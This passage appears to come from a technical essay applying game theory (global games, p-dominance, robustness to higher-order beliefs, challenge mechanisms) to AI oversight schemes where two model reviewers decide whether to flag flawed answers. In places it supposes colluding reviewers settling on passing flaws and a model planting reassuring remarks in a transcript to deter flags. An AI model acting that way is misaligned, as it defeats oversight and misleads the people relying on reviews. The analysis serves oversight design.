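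Suppose both reviewers flag when their estimate is above some cutoff k, and A's estimate is exactly k. A expects the severity to be k. B's estimate differs from A's only because of the errors, and A has no reason to think that its own error is the larger or the smaller one. So A gives probability 1/2 to B's estimate being higher, in which case B flags. The expected payoff from flagging is

½ × k + ½ × (k − 1) = k − ½.

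At the cutoff a reviewer must be indifferent between flagging and passing, so k = 1/2.

The only cutoff the reviewers can share in equilibrium is therefore 1/2. Repeatedly deleting dominated strategies shows that no other strategy is rationalizable. As an example, suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

1. A reviewer with an estimate below 0 passes whatever its partner does.
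2. At best, then, B flags whenever its estimate is above 0. If A's estimate is only slightly above 0, there is nearly an even chance that B's is below 0, and flagging has a negative expected payoff. This holds up to an estimate of about 0.15.
3. Both reviewers therefore pass below 0.15. By the same calculation they pass below 0.25, then below 0.31, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.43, and the bound keeps rising towards 0.5.

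The same thing happens from the other end. A reviewer with an estimate above 1 always flags, so its partner flags above 0.85, then above 0.75, and so on down to 0.5. The two processes meet there, so each reviewer has only one strategy left, flagging above 0.5 and passing below it.

Smaller errors lengthen the argument without moving the cutoff. With a standard deviation of 0.01, step 2 reaches only 0.03. Morris and Shin point out that a reviewer can make the same choices with a crude rule, without working through every step. It can estimate the severity, treat its partner as equally likely to flag or pass, and pick the better action. Whether language models do anything like this is an empirical question.

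### Noise can remove either equilibrium

At t = 0.4, flagging together would give each reviewer a payoff of 0.4, and both would prefer that to passing. But each reviewer flags only when their estimate of t exceeds 0.5. With errors of standard deviation 0.05, that happens only 2.3% of the time, so both pass on about 95% of such answers. The reviewers would do better to flag every flaw with t above 0 together, but they let through most of those with t between 0 and 1/2.

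Reviewers can be nearly certain about the severity and still pass. Suppose both estimates are 0.4 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.006. Both reviewers pass, even though each is at least 99% sure that the severity exceeds 0.2, at least 99% sure that its partner is that sure, and so on for ten levels. Morris and Shin show that in this game it is never common p-belief, for any p above 1/2, that the severity exceeds a given level. This is because a reviewer whose estimate equals that level always thinks there is an even chance that its partner's estimate is below it.

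At t = 0.6, the same noise helps oversight. If the severity were common knowledge, "both pass" would be an equilibrium, since a lone flagger loses 0.4, and two lazy or colluding reviewers could settle on it. With small private errors, they can't sustain it. Flagging spreads from the glaring cases to less severe ones, and both reviewers flag about 95% of the time. Higher-order uncertainty can therefore support or destroy honesty, depending on which side of 1/2 the payoffs fall.

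With noise, the reviewers still sometimes fail to coordinate. When t is 0.5, each flags half the time, independently of the other, so only one reviewer flags in half of such cases. Smaller errors narrow the range of severities where these split decisions are common.

Small noise selects the *risk-dominant* action, which in a symmetric game is the best action if the partner is equally likely to take either one. With general payoffs, a reviewer that gives its partner a 50% chance of flagging expects (M − L)/2 from flagging, so flagging is risk-dominant when M exceeds L. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions each, repeated deletion of dominated strategies forces players to follow risk dominance as the noise vanishes. This limit does not depend on the shape of the error distribution.

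Their theorem also covers players with different payoffs. Yildiz, in *Global Games*, gives a convenient test, which is to add up the two players' thresholds, where a player's threshold is the lowest probability of the other taking part at which it will take part too. If the total is below 1, the equilibrium in which both take part is risk-dominant. Suppose A flags when it thinks B will flag with probability at least 0.3, while B needs 0.6. The total is 0.9, so A's low threshold makes up for B's high one and vanishing noise selects "both flag", even though B would pass if it thought A equally likely to flag or pass.

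### p-dominance and the reward for a lone flag

*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) introduced a scale on which risk dominance is one point. A pair of actions is *p-dominant* if each action is a best response whenever a player expects the other to follow the pair with probability at least p. The lower p is, the less confident each player needs to be that the other will follow the pair. At p = 0 each action is dominant, and at p = 1/2 the pair is risk-dominant in a symmetric two-player, two-action game. Every Nash equilibrium is 1-dominant, since each action only has to be a best response for a player who is certain that the other will follow the pair.

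In the two-reviewer game, the smallest p for "both flag" is L/(L + M), the threshold from the earlier calculations. For "both pass" it is M/(L + M), and the two always add up to 1. A designer can move the game along the scale by changing what a lone correct flag pays. With M = 1:

| Payoff of a lone correct flag | Smallest p for "both flag" | Smallest p for "both pass" | Small noise selects |
|---|---|---|---|
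| −9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | both pass |
| −2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | both pass |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | both flag |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | both flag |

If a lone correct flag earns anything, "both pass" stops being an equilibrium. But the weak judge can't check lone flags, so it can't give correct ones a higher reward. Suppose an expert audits a share a of lone flags, and each correct flag earns 1 if audited and loses 2 otherwise. A lone correct flag is then worth 3a − 2 on average. Auditing just over a third of lone flags raises this above −1, which is enough for small noise to select flagging. Making flagging dominant requires auditing two-thirds. Risk dominance therefore takes about half as many audits, but it protects the protocol only if the reviewers' beliefs have the structure of a global game.

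A reward for passing moves the cutoff the other way. If a designer gives reviewers 0.1 whenever they pass, perhaps to discourage frivolous flags, the cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and reviewers now pass flaws that fall between the two. Morris and Shin find a similar side effect in lending. More collateral gives creditors more when a project fails, but it also makes them quicker to pull out, so more projects fail.

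Shin and colleagues also measure how far doubt can spread under a given arrangement of information. The arrangement's *belief potential* is roughly the highest p at which a rare event can influence everyone through a chain of beliefs that each have probability at least p. If the p an equilibrium needs is below this number, it is the only equilibrium left. This fits the email game, where passing spread through beliefs of probability 0.5025. That is above the 1/3 that "both pass" needs when L = 2 and below the 2/3 it needs when L = 0.5.

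### What the argument needs

The reviewers' incentives must be *strategic complements*, meaning that flagging becomes more attractive as the partner becomes more likely to flag. Any game with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria has this property. A bounty that pays a reviewer only for being the sole finder of a flaw lacks it, because a reviewer earns nothing for flagging if the partner flags too. Morris and Shin note that when complementarity fails at the cutoff, some error distributions have no equilibrium with a shared cutoff.

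Each action must also be dominant at some severities, which can be very unlikely as long as the reviewers consider them possible. In most review tasks, sound answers provide the region where passing is dominant. A region where flagging is dominant is harder to get, since it requires flaws for which the judge would reward a single flag. If the reviewers are sure that no such flaw exists, flagging has no region to spread from, and "always pass" remains an equilibrium at every severity. This is why "always pass" survived in the email game even with a low penalty. A designer could create the missing region by guaranteeing a reward for a lone flag on some class of obvious errors, even if such errors almost never occur.

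Private errors affect the argument only through what the reviewers believe about each other. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, define a player's *rank belief* as the probability the player assigns to its own payoff parameter (here, its estimate of the severity) being higher than the other player's. They show that each player has a single rationalizable action whenever there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs. If those beliefs are 50–50, that action is the risk-dominant one. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, extend the condition to very large populations without assuming a shared prior. They observe that much of the literature openly treats the prior and the noisy signals mainly as an indirect way to make players unsure what others will do.

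So two AI reviewers needn't start from the same probabilities, as long as each thinks it is equally likely to be the more or the less alarmed one, and this is common belief between them. But two copies of one model might expect to reach exactly the same estimate. If a reviewer is certain of this, it is no longer uncertain about its rank, and both equilibria return. Partly shared errors are less of a problem. With a flat prior, any independent error keeps the probability of being the more alarmed reviewer at one half, however small that error is compared with the shared one.

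Models use the normal distribution for convenience, but some signals are far from normal. For example, a reviewer might count the mistakes it finds. In *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations*, Vasconcelos and Touri (2025) study agents that observe such counts and prove that equilibria with cutoffs exist under certain conditions. This does not establish that there is only one equilibrium, and they note that the exact cutoffs are hard to compute for a finite group.

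### What a shared transcript does

So far the reviewers have had nothing in common to go on except a vague prior. A shared transcript changes this, because each can read it and knows that the other can. Suppose it leads both of them to expect a severity of y, with a standard deviation of τ around it, while their private errors have a standard deviation of σ. Morris and Shin show that there is a single equilibrium for every y if

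(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

Otherwise there are several equilibria for some values of y. A unique equilibrium therefore requires private estimates to be precise relative to public ones, and the requirement tightens quickly as the public estimates become more precise. If τ is 0.2, σ can be at most about 0.13. If a more informative transcript halves τ to 0.1, σ can be at most about 0.034. With a very precise transcript, either action is rationalizable whenever y and the reviewer's own updated estimate both lie between 0 and 1.

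At t = 0.4, a precise transcript makes flagging possible again, as a shared record did in the email game. At t = 0.6, however, private noise made both reviewers flag, and a precise transcript makes it possible again for both to pass. In this model, a designer who has already set M above L has a reason to keep the reviewers' assessments private until both have decided.

The transcript also strongly affects reviewers' choices while the equilibrium is still unique. Take τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1. If the transcript suggests a severity of 0.4, a reviewer flags only when its overall estimate, which already includes the transcript, is above 0.73. If the transcript suggests 0.6, that threshold falls to 0.27. The transcript affects the choice twice, as evidence about the flaw and as evidence about what the partner will do. Morris and Shin call the ratio of the total effect to the purely informational one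 the *publicity multiplier*. With these numbers and y = 0.5, it is about 15. A model that defends its flawed answer with a reassuring remark in the transcript could therefore deter flags far more than the remark's value as evidence justifies.

This complicates the claim that small noise selects the risk-dominant action. Van Damme and Carlsson let the private errors vanish while holding the public information fixed. Yildiz shrinks the private and public errors together at suitable rates, and shows that the cutoff can then be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on y. For instance, when y = 0.65, the cutoff can fall to 0.4. This changes few cases, because nearly all answers then have a severity close to y, and at those severities the reviewers still take the risk-dominant action. The exceptions are surprises, such as an answer much worse than the transcript suggests.

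Surprises can also have the opposite effect. In *Crises*, Morris and Yildiz (2016) assume that large shifts affecting everyone are much more common than a normal distribution would imply, while large individual errors remain rare. A reviewer that finds an unexpectedly serious flaw then attributes it to the answer rather than to its own misreading. Its rank belief is close to 50–50, meaning it thinks its partner's estimate is about as likely to be higher than its own as lower. If flagging is risk-dominant, it is therefore the only rationalizable choice, even though neither kind of noise is vanishing. With normal distributions of known variance, the same reviewer would attribute part of the surprise to its own error and expect its partner to be less alarmed. Morris and Yildiz regard their assumption as natural when people are unsure how their environment works, and a deployed model facing an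 unfamiliar kind of answer may be in the same position.

Real transcripts include what the reviewers themselves write, which further weakens the case for a unique equilibrium. *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria* reports that global games often have several equilibria when the players' information depends on strategic choices, such as a policymaker's in that paper. Communication can help, though. Morris and Shin describe a version in which two players announce their estimates before acting, and each receives a small extra payoff d if the other takes the risky action. If d is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both report honestly and take the risk whenever it is worth taking together. If d is positive, each wants the other to take the risk even when it does not plan to do so itself, and full honesty is no longer an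 equilibrium. A team bonus for every flaw that anyone flags would have this effect on reviewers.

### More reviewers and more options

The 50–50 rule extends to larger groups in which everyone has the same payoffs and two actions. Each player acts as if every number of others joining in, from none to all, were equally likely. Suppose that a judge acts when at least two reviewers flag, and that M = 1 and L = 2 as before. With n reviewers, one that flags assigns probability 1/n to being the only one, so it expects (1 − 1/n) × 1 − (1/n) × 2, or 1 − 3/n. This is negative for two reviewers, zero for three and positive for four. Small noise therefore selects flagging if two reviewers are added to the original pair, without changing the rewards. But if the judge waits for three flags out of four, a reviewer that flags has only an even chance of enough support, and small noise selects passing again.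 The agents in *Be Careful Who You Trust* play a threshold game of this type, in which everyone playing safe is no longer an equilibrium once a single risk-taker is enough for success.

Giving reviewers more options can make the outcome harder to predict. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium selection in global games with strategic complementarities*, prove that vanishing noise still leaves a single outcome with many players and many actions, provided that actions and severities can be ordered and players have more reason to choose higher actions when others do. But that outcome may depend on the distribution of the errors, even with just two players who have identical payoffs and four actions each. If two reviewers grade a flaw from 0 to 3, the grades they give in equilibrium could therefore depend on the distribution of their errors, which a developer is unlikely to know in detail.

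Small noise may not even select a single outcome when the uncertainty has several dimensions, such as separate doubts about a flaw's severity and about the downside of acting on it. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) describes Veiel's result that, with two players and many actions, uniqueness fails if the players' improving moves can form certain kinds of cycle. Contagion then keeps cycling and never settles on one pair of actions. A plain choice between flagging and passing avoids both problems. Kajii and Morris's stricter test requires an equilibrium to survive every small change in beliefs, not only the kind that noisy estimates produce.

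## How much of an equilibrium prediction survives small changes in beliefs

Doubt made both reviewers pass in the email game, while in a global game it could push them either way. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, proved more generally that if a player has several rationalizable actions, a suitably chosen but arbitrarily small change in its beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable action.

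The theorem needs payoff uncertainty to be *rich*, meaning that each action of each player is strictly dominant in some possible state of the world. The two-reviewer game meets this condition if, as in the global game, some answers may be sound and others may have a flaw so glaring that flagging is dominant. By the theorem, if an action is rationalizable for a type in a model with finitely many types, then for every number k there is another type whose first k orders of belief are almost the same and for which that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only rationalizable action after any small enough further change to the new type's beliefs.

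### Moving a mistake up the hierarchy

Suppose it is common knowledge that the flaw is ordinary, with M = 1 and L = 2. Flagging and passing are then both rationalizable. The proof makes flagging the only rationalizable action by moving a mistaken belief further and further up the hierarchy of beliefs.

1. Start with a reviewer B that is certain the flaw is glaring. It flags whatever A does.
2. Let A be certain that the flaw is ordinary and that B is the reviewer in step 1. A expects a flag, so it flags. Its belief about the flaw is the same as under common knowledge, and only its belief about B's belief has changed.
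3. Let B be certain that the flaw is ordinary and that A is the reviewer in step 2. B flags too. It is now right about the flaw and about A's view of the flaw, and its first odd belief is of the third order.

After 51 steps in the chain, a reviewer's beliefs match common knowledge of an ordinary flaw at the first 50 levels and differ at the 51st. If the chain starts from a reviewer that is certain the answer is sound, passing is the only rationalizable action at every step.

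In other games, an action may make sense only for a player that is unsure what its partner will do. Weinstein and Yildiz then keep the player's probabilities but assign them to partners that each have only one rationalizable action. They break any ties by adding a tiny probability of the state in which the desired action is dominant.

The reviewers in these steps are wrong about each other, but the theorem also holds when all players share a prior. Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with a reversed email game. In a version with two reviewers, 60% of answers have a glaring flaw and 40% have an ordinary one. Flagging a glaring flaw has a payoff of 1 whether or not the partner also flags it. Only reviewer A learns which kind of flaw the answer has. If it is ordinary, the computers exchange messages as before, but each message has a 60% chance of being lost.

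A flags a glaring flaw. If B has received nothing, it thinks the flaw is glaring with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 5/7. Flagging then earns B at least 5/7 × 1 − 2/7 × 2 = 1/7, so B flags. If A has sent one message and heard nothing back, it thinks with probability 5/7 that the message was lost and B has received nothing. By the same calculation, A flags too, as does each reviewer after any further messages. An observer who could check only the first ten levels of knowledge could not tell this game from the original email game, where the reviewers always pass.

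### Choosing the honest equilibrium

Game theorists call a rule for choosing among equilibria a *refinement*. One picks the equilibrium with the highest payoff for every player, and another picks the risk-dominant one. Weinstein and Yildiz call a refinement's prediction robust if, under the same refinement, it stays true for every type whose beliefs are close enough to the assumed ones. They prove that each rationalizable action is the only rationalizable one for some types with nearby beliefs, so every refinement must select it for them. A prediction is therefore robust only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, which means it can be made without the refinement.

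If an answer has an ordinary flaw, choosing the equilibrium with the highest payoff predicts that it will be flagged, while choosing the risk-dominant equilibrium predicts that it will be passed. Neither prediction is robust to small changes in beliefs. The prediction that a sound answer will be passed is robust, because passing is the only rationalizable action. In Qiu and colleagues' peer scoring, the high payoff of the honest equilibrium gives no robust reason to expect honesty if payoff uncertainty is rich and dishonest answers are also rationalizable.

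The theorem limits what a designer can predict, but it doesn't imply that the models behave erratically. Weinstein and Yildiz also show that every type has others arbitrarily close to it with exactly one rationalizable action, though they warn that this doesn't make such types common in a probabilistic sense. A reviewer may therefore have only one rationalizable action, but its designer can't tell which because it depends on levels of belief the designer can't observe.

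### What counts as a small change

Weinstein and Yildiz treat two types as close if they almost agree on the first k orders of belief for some large k. They do this because an outsider can learn only finitely many orders, and those only imprecisely. A developer who questions a reviewer about its partner has the same limitation.

Common p-belief is a stricter standard because it restricts beliefs at every order at once. A long exchange in the email game brings a reviewer close to common knowledge by the first measure but not by common p-belief. Strict equilibria survive changes that are small by the stricter standard, as Kajii and Morris (2019) recall in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*. Weinstein and Yildiz object that nobody can check for common p-belief without knowing the whole infinite hierarchy of beliefs.

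That objection is weaker against someone who designs the channel, because a reliable shared transcript is a reason to expect common p-belief about its contents. But it isn't a reason to expect common p-belief about the reviewers' goals, since neither reviewer can infer those goals from the transcript.

A third approach treats two types as close only if they would act similarly in every game. Predictions then survive small changes by definition, but it is hard to work out which beliefs are close. This approach can also distinguish types whose beliefs agree up to order k. Models with a shared prior can match any beliefs up to order k, but Weinstein and Yildiz note that such models can't always match behaviour, because players with different priors may accept bets that players with a shared prior would refuse.

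### Doubting some payoffs but not others

The richness condition lets every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs fail at once. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that this test is often needlessly demanding. Penta first identifies each player's actions that are the only rationalizable choice under some beliefs. A small change in beliefs can then make a rationalizable action the only rationalizable one if it belongs to this set and the player can justify it by expecting the others to choose from their own such sets.

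If the reviewers have common knowledge that no flaw is glaring, passing is a best response to passing in every state. No beliefs can therefore make flagging the only rationalizable action, but small changes in beliefs can make passing the only one. This makes "both pass" a robust prediction.

A designer could add the missing possibility by guaranteeing a reward for lone flags on some obvious errors, which is what let flagging spread in a global game. Under the structure theorem, the bad prediction would then no longer be robust, but neither would any other. The change still helps if the remaining doubts resemble the noise in a global game and M is larger than L, because that kind of noise then favours flagging.

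### Players that may stop reasoning

The theorem also assumes that players can reason to any depth and have common belief that they all can. Heifetz and Kets (2018) relax that assumption in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* and show that, for a class of models, every strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium is then robust. A refinement that chooses among strict equilibria can therefore make robust predictions.

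The doubt about players' depth of reasoning can be very small. In a 2014 version, Heifetz and Kets include players who think that the other player's reasoning might have limited depth, or that the other player might think so. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* extends the result for global games to cases where limited depth is only an "extremely remote rumor".

The email game suggests why depth of reasoning matters. A reviewer that has exchanged fifty messages but can follow only ten steps of the contagion argument never reaches a reason to pass. However, "both pass" is as strict an equilibrium as "both flag", so limited depth protects both equilibria equally. Limited depth makes it worth asking again which equilibrium models will choose, but doesn't answer the question.

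### Rare exceptions

A developer may know how often models deviate from their intended goals, even if it can't read their beliefs about each other. *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1995) provides a test for this situation. The test covers every variant of a game in which, with prior probability 1 − ε, the payoffs are as described and each player knows its own payoffs. Otherwise, the payoffs can be anything. An equilibrium is robust if, for all small enough ε, every variant has some equilibrium in which the actions occur with nearly the same frequencies as in the original.

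This test is milder than the structure theorem's. It excludes the reversed email game because 60% of the answers there have different payoffs from the game under study. "Both flag" still fails the test when M = 1 and L = 2, the payoffs in Kajii and Morris's example. Suppose the answer is always flawed, each message between the computers has a 1% chance of being lost, and the only unusual feature is that B always passes if it has received exactly 100 messages. This happens in 0.27% of cases. But if A has received 99 or 100 messages, it thinks there is about an even chance that B has received exactly 100, and a one-third chance is enough to deter A from flagging. So A passes, which gives B a reason to pass at 99 and 101 messages. The same reasoning extends to lower and higher counts until neither reviewer flags at any count.

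Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium is robust to small changes in beliefs if it is the game's only *correlated equilibrium*. The definition uses a hypothetical mediator who draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring the advice. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but a game may also have others. In a variant of the game with slightly different beliefs, private information can coordinate the players as the mediator's advice would, so equilibrium behaviour is always close to some correlated equilibrium of the original game. If there is only one, behaviour must be close to it.

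Two-player zero-sum games with a single Nash equilibrium meet this condition. *Strong robustness to incomplete information and the uniqueness of a correlated equilibrium* (Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel, 2022) proves a sharper result. Under some continuity requirements, *all* equilibria of nearby variants stay close to a Nash equilibrium if and only if that equilibrium is the unique correlated equilibrium.

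"Close" here refers to average frequencies. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and in equilibrium both choose at random. Kajii and Morris describe a variant in which each player's private information fully determines whether they choose heads or tails. All four combinations still occur about equally often, so the prediction holds on average even though no individual choice is random.

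Small changes in beliefs can overturn an equilibrium prediction even when the game has only one Nash equilibrium. In another of their games, three players form a ring, and each can play heads or tails as a bet that its coin will differ from its neighbour's. A player gets 1 for a winning bet, -1 for a losing bet, 0 for a bet against a neighbour that stays out, and 1/4 for staying out. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to stay out. But a player that is more than 5/8 sure of its neighbour's coin prefers to bet, so a rare type that always plays heads can start a chain of bets after which nobody stays out.

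An equilibrium also passes if it is p-dominant and the confidence levels that the players need add up to less than 1. Two reviewers with the same payoffs must each need less than 1/2, so "both flag" passes when L is below M. With three players the average must be below 1/3, and the condition keeps tightening as the group grows. For two players who each need p, the proof shows that the payoffs are common p-belief with probability at least

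1 − ε × (1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

With M = 1 and L = 0.5, p is 1/3. If there is a 1% chance that either reviewer's payoffs differ from those described, there is an equilibrium in which both reviewers flag a flawed answer at least 98% of the time. Raising L to 0.8 lowers this bound to 95%.

These results depend on a shared prior, which two models from different developers may well lack. Weinstein and Yildiz report that without one, an equilibrium can pass the test only if all players but one have dominant strategies. However, Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium survives if each reviewer's quirks are independent of the other's information. In their example, doubt could spread only because A's message count was evidence about B's quirk.

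### Debates that unfold in rounds

A plan for a whole debate can't be strictly dominant, because part of it covers situations that may never arise, so the original richness condition fails when players move in turn. Later work recovered the theorem under weaker conditions, and *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2012) extended it to games without a fixed end. Weinstein and Yildiz also illustrate a limitation with a prisoner's dilemma played twice, where a small change in beliefs can make tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) the only rationalizable plan. Two players with such beliefs would cooperate in both rounds, but each would have thought this outcome unlikely beforehand.

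Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, drops the richness assumption and lets the analyst choose which facts are open to doubt. In one example, player 1 can leave, which gives each player 2, or enter a game where both choose left or right. Matching choices give each player 3, and a mismatch gives both 0. If this is common knowledge, every strategy is rationalizable. Wang then adds a possible state in which "enter and go left" is dominant for player 1, though both players still start out certain that the state is the original one. The strongest robust prediction is then that player 1 enters and both go left. If a mirror-image state that favours right is also possible, small changes in beliefs can single out any strategy, so no prediction that rules out a strategy is robust. In the two-reviewer game, the possibility of sound answers and of glaring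 flaws has the same effect.

Doubt about who sees what can support flagging a flawed answer even when L is larger than M, provided that the flaw and the rewards are common knowledge. Wang also considers two players who agree about the payoffs but may be unsure, at some level of the hierarchy, whether one will see the other's action before choosing. One robust prediction includes only the action each player would choose if it moved first and the other could see its move, and its best response to the action the other would choose in that position. When the answer is flawed, both of these are to flag it. A reviewer that expects its partner to see its verdict flags because the partner will follow, a partner that expects to face such a reviewer also flags, and the same reasoning continues up the hierarchy.

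Players can also learn from surprising moves. *Strong rationalizability* requires a player to keep believing that its opponent is rational as long as the observed moves allow it. A debater faced with an unexpected concession would look for a sensible plan behind it before deciding that its opponent was confused. Wang proves that predictions based on this principle are robust. But if payoff uncertainty is rich, the principle adds nothing, because a surprising move could always make sense for an opponent with unusual goals. It helps in debate only if what debaters may suspect about each other's goals is limited.

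### Which test fits which worry

The right test depends on what a designer is unsure about. The last column covers a flawed answer with M = 1 and L = 2.

| Worry about the models | Relevant test | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can limit their possible goals or their suspicions of each other | Weinstein and Yildiz | No prediction of either action |
| A small, known share have odd goals, and others may hold clues about which | Kajii and Morris | "Both pass" only |
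| A small, known share have odd goals, independently of what the others know | Kajii and Morris, with independent types | Both equilibria |
| They may miss entries in a shared record | Common p-belief | Both equilibria, if p is at least 2/3 |
| They may be unsure who sees whose verdict | Wang | "Both flag" |

A developer that runs many copies of its own reviewers can estimate how often a quirk occurs and has some reason to think the copies expect similar frequencies, so the test with a small, known share of odd models suits that case. When a deployed model meets partners from other developers, there may be no trustworthy estimate and no shared prior. The structure theorem is then the safer guide, and a designer should rely only on behaviour that holds for every rationalizable strategy.

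## Cross-examination by challenge

In cross-examination the models take turns, unlike in the two-reviewer game, where each model chose its verdict without seeing the other's. Economists have long used turn-taking of this kind to eliminate unwanted equilibria, by letting one party challenge another's report and then testing the reporter. The method works perfectly if both parties know the facts and this is common knowledge, but a small doubt about what the other party saw can make it fail.

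### A report, a challenge and a test

In *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Moore and Repullo (1988) studied parties who know something that a court or planner can't observe. In their simplest design, one party reports what it knows, and the other either agrees, which ends the matter, or challenges the report. After a challenge, the reporter must choose between two options, picked so that an honest reporter prefers one and a liar prefers the other. A version for settings with money adds fines that make both lying and challenging the truth costly.

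*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which a seller has an item worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. The buyer and seller want the price to equal the true value. Both can see the quality, but a court can't.

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". After "high", the buyer pays 14 and the game ends.
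2. After "low", the seller can let the announcement stand, in which case the buyer pays 10 and the game ends.
3. If the seller challenges instead, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the item for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays the third party 9 as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

After a challenge, the payoffs are as follows, the buyer's first:

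| True quality | Buyer accepts the offer | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| High | −1, 15 | −2, −2 |
| Low | −5, 15 | −4, −4 |

Backward induction solves the game from the last move to the first. If the quality is high, a challenged buyer accepts, since −1 is better than −2. The seller foresees this and challenges a false "low", because 15 is better than the 10 from not challenging. The buyer foresees the challenge and tells the truth, which gives a payoff of 0 instead of −1. If the quality is low, a challenged buyer refuses. A challenge would then leave the seller with −4 instead of 10, so the seller doesn't challenge and the buyer can truthfully say "low". Truth-telling is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and nobody pays a fine in it.

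These designs are very powerful in theory. Moore and Repullo show that if there are at least three parties and some good, such as money, that they all want, a mechanism with at most three stages can enforce any rule that assigns an outcome to each state of the facts. Two parties are often sufficient if the fines can be large enough.

### A doubt about who saw what

Now suppose each party sees only a private signal of the quality. High and low quality are equally likely, the buyer's signal is wrong about once in 10,000 times, and the seller's about once in 100. If the buyer always reports honestly, a seller who has seen a high signal and hears "low" infers that the buyer saw a low signal. The buyer's signal is much more reliable, so the quality is low with probability 99.5%, and the seller doesn't challenge. But then a buyer with a high signal can say "low" unchallenged and earn about 4 instead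 of 0. The buyer therefore can't always be honest in any equilibrium.

Randomizing doesn't restore the intended behaviour. If the seller challenged nearly every "low" that contradicted its own signal, the buyer would strictly prefer to tell the truth after either signal. The seller would then have a reason to defer to the buyer, and the problem would return. Aghion and colleagues prove that as the noise vanishes, no equilibrium approaches the one in which both parties act as intended.

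With these particular signals the damage is modest. In one equilibrium, a buyer with a high signal lies just under 3% of the time, and a seller with a contradicting signal challenges about 80% of the time. The lying rate shrinks along with the noise, so the price is nearly always right.

A different pattern of errors allows a much worse equilibrium. Suppose the two signals almost never disagree unless the quality is low. With a noise level of 1%, a disagreement then means low quality with probability 99.3%. In the worse equilibrium, the buyer says "low" whatever signal it saw, and the seller never challenges. Since nobody expects a challenge, the buyer can take one as a sign that the seller saw a low signal. A buyer with a high signal would then conclude that the signals disagree and the quality is probably low, so it would refuse the offer at 6. A seller who foresees this refusal expects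 −2 at best from challenging, compared with 10 from keeping quiet.

If high quality were common knowledge, these strategies would still be a Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame-perfect one, because a challenged buyer would accept. Noise makes refusal reasonable. The result is a *sequential equilibrium*, which specifies beliefs as well as strategies. Even after an unexpected move, the beliefs must be the limit of what Bayes' rule would give if players sometimes made every possible move by mistake, as those mistakes become rarer. Real players may not hold these beliefs, which require a seller with a low signal to be much more likely to challenge by mistake than one with a high signal, even though the low-signal seller would lose more by it.

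When both signals are right, the true quality is common p-belief with p close to 1. Strict equilibria survive noise this small, but the honest equilibrium isn't strict. When the quality is high and the buyer says so, the seller never has to decide whether to challenge, so it would lose nothing by planning not to challenge.

### Which rules are exposed

Aghion and colleagues extend the result to every mechanism that has finitely many stages and moves and lets players see all earlier moves. Suppose such a mechanism enforces a rule under common knowledge, and the rule is not *Maskin monotonic*. Then some form of noise in the players' information creates a sequential equilibrium whose outcome stays wrong in at least one state, however small the noise becomes.

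Suppose an outcome is right in one state, and in a second state no player prefers any alternative to it that they didn't already prefer in the first. Under Maskin monotonicity, a rule must then choose the same outcome in both states. In the example, trading at 10 is right when the quality is low. When the quality is high, the buyer likes that trade at least as much, and the seller cares only about money. A monotonic rule would therefore set a price of 10 in both states, but the parties want the price to depend on quality.

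Moore and Repullo use the example of a bridge to show why sensible rules often fail this condition. Suppose each household values a bridge at 1, and together they value it at more than it costs. If one household's value rises to 100, the bridge is still worth building, but a monotonic rule couldn't charge that household more.

The proof uses the fact that if a rule isn't monotonic, the strategies that produce the right outcome in one state are also a Nash equilibrium in another state, where that outcome is wrong. A mechanism with several stages rules out this bad equilibrium by making it depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. But a little noise can lead players to hold beliefs under which carrying out the threat makes sense, so the bad equilibrium can survive.

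This attack is narrower than the structure theorem's. Aghion and colleagues disturb only the players' information about the facts and keep each player's payoff from each outcome fixed, so no player has an odd taste for challenging or for telling the truth. Their theorem guarantees a bad equilibrium only for *some* small noise, and good equilibria may exist beside it. Monotonic rules are safer because, under a slightly stronger condition, a designer can often enforce them through simultaneous moves in a way that survives small amounts of noise.

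### When each party knows its own preferences

In the bad equilibrium, the buyer learns about its own valuation from the seller's challenge. In *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a Bank of England staff working paper, Eccles and Wegner (2016) argue that people usually know their own preferences and are unsure only about other people's. They prove that under this restriction, any rule that two players can enforce by each moving once, in turn, can still be enforced under small noise.

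In their example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, which the worker accepts or declines. Able workers have better alternatives and would decline the low wage. If workers know how able they are, the firm does best to follow its slightly noisy signal of their ability, offering the high wage to those who seem able and the low wage to the rest. If only the firm knows, there is another equilibrium in which it offers everyone the high wage, because workers would take a low offer as a sign that they are able and decline it.

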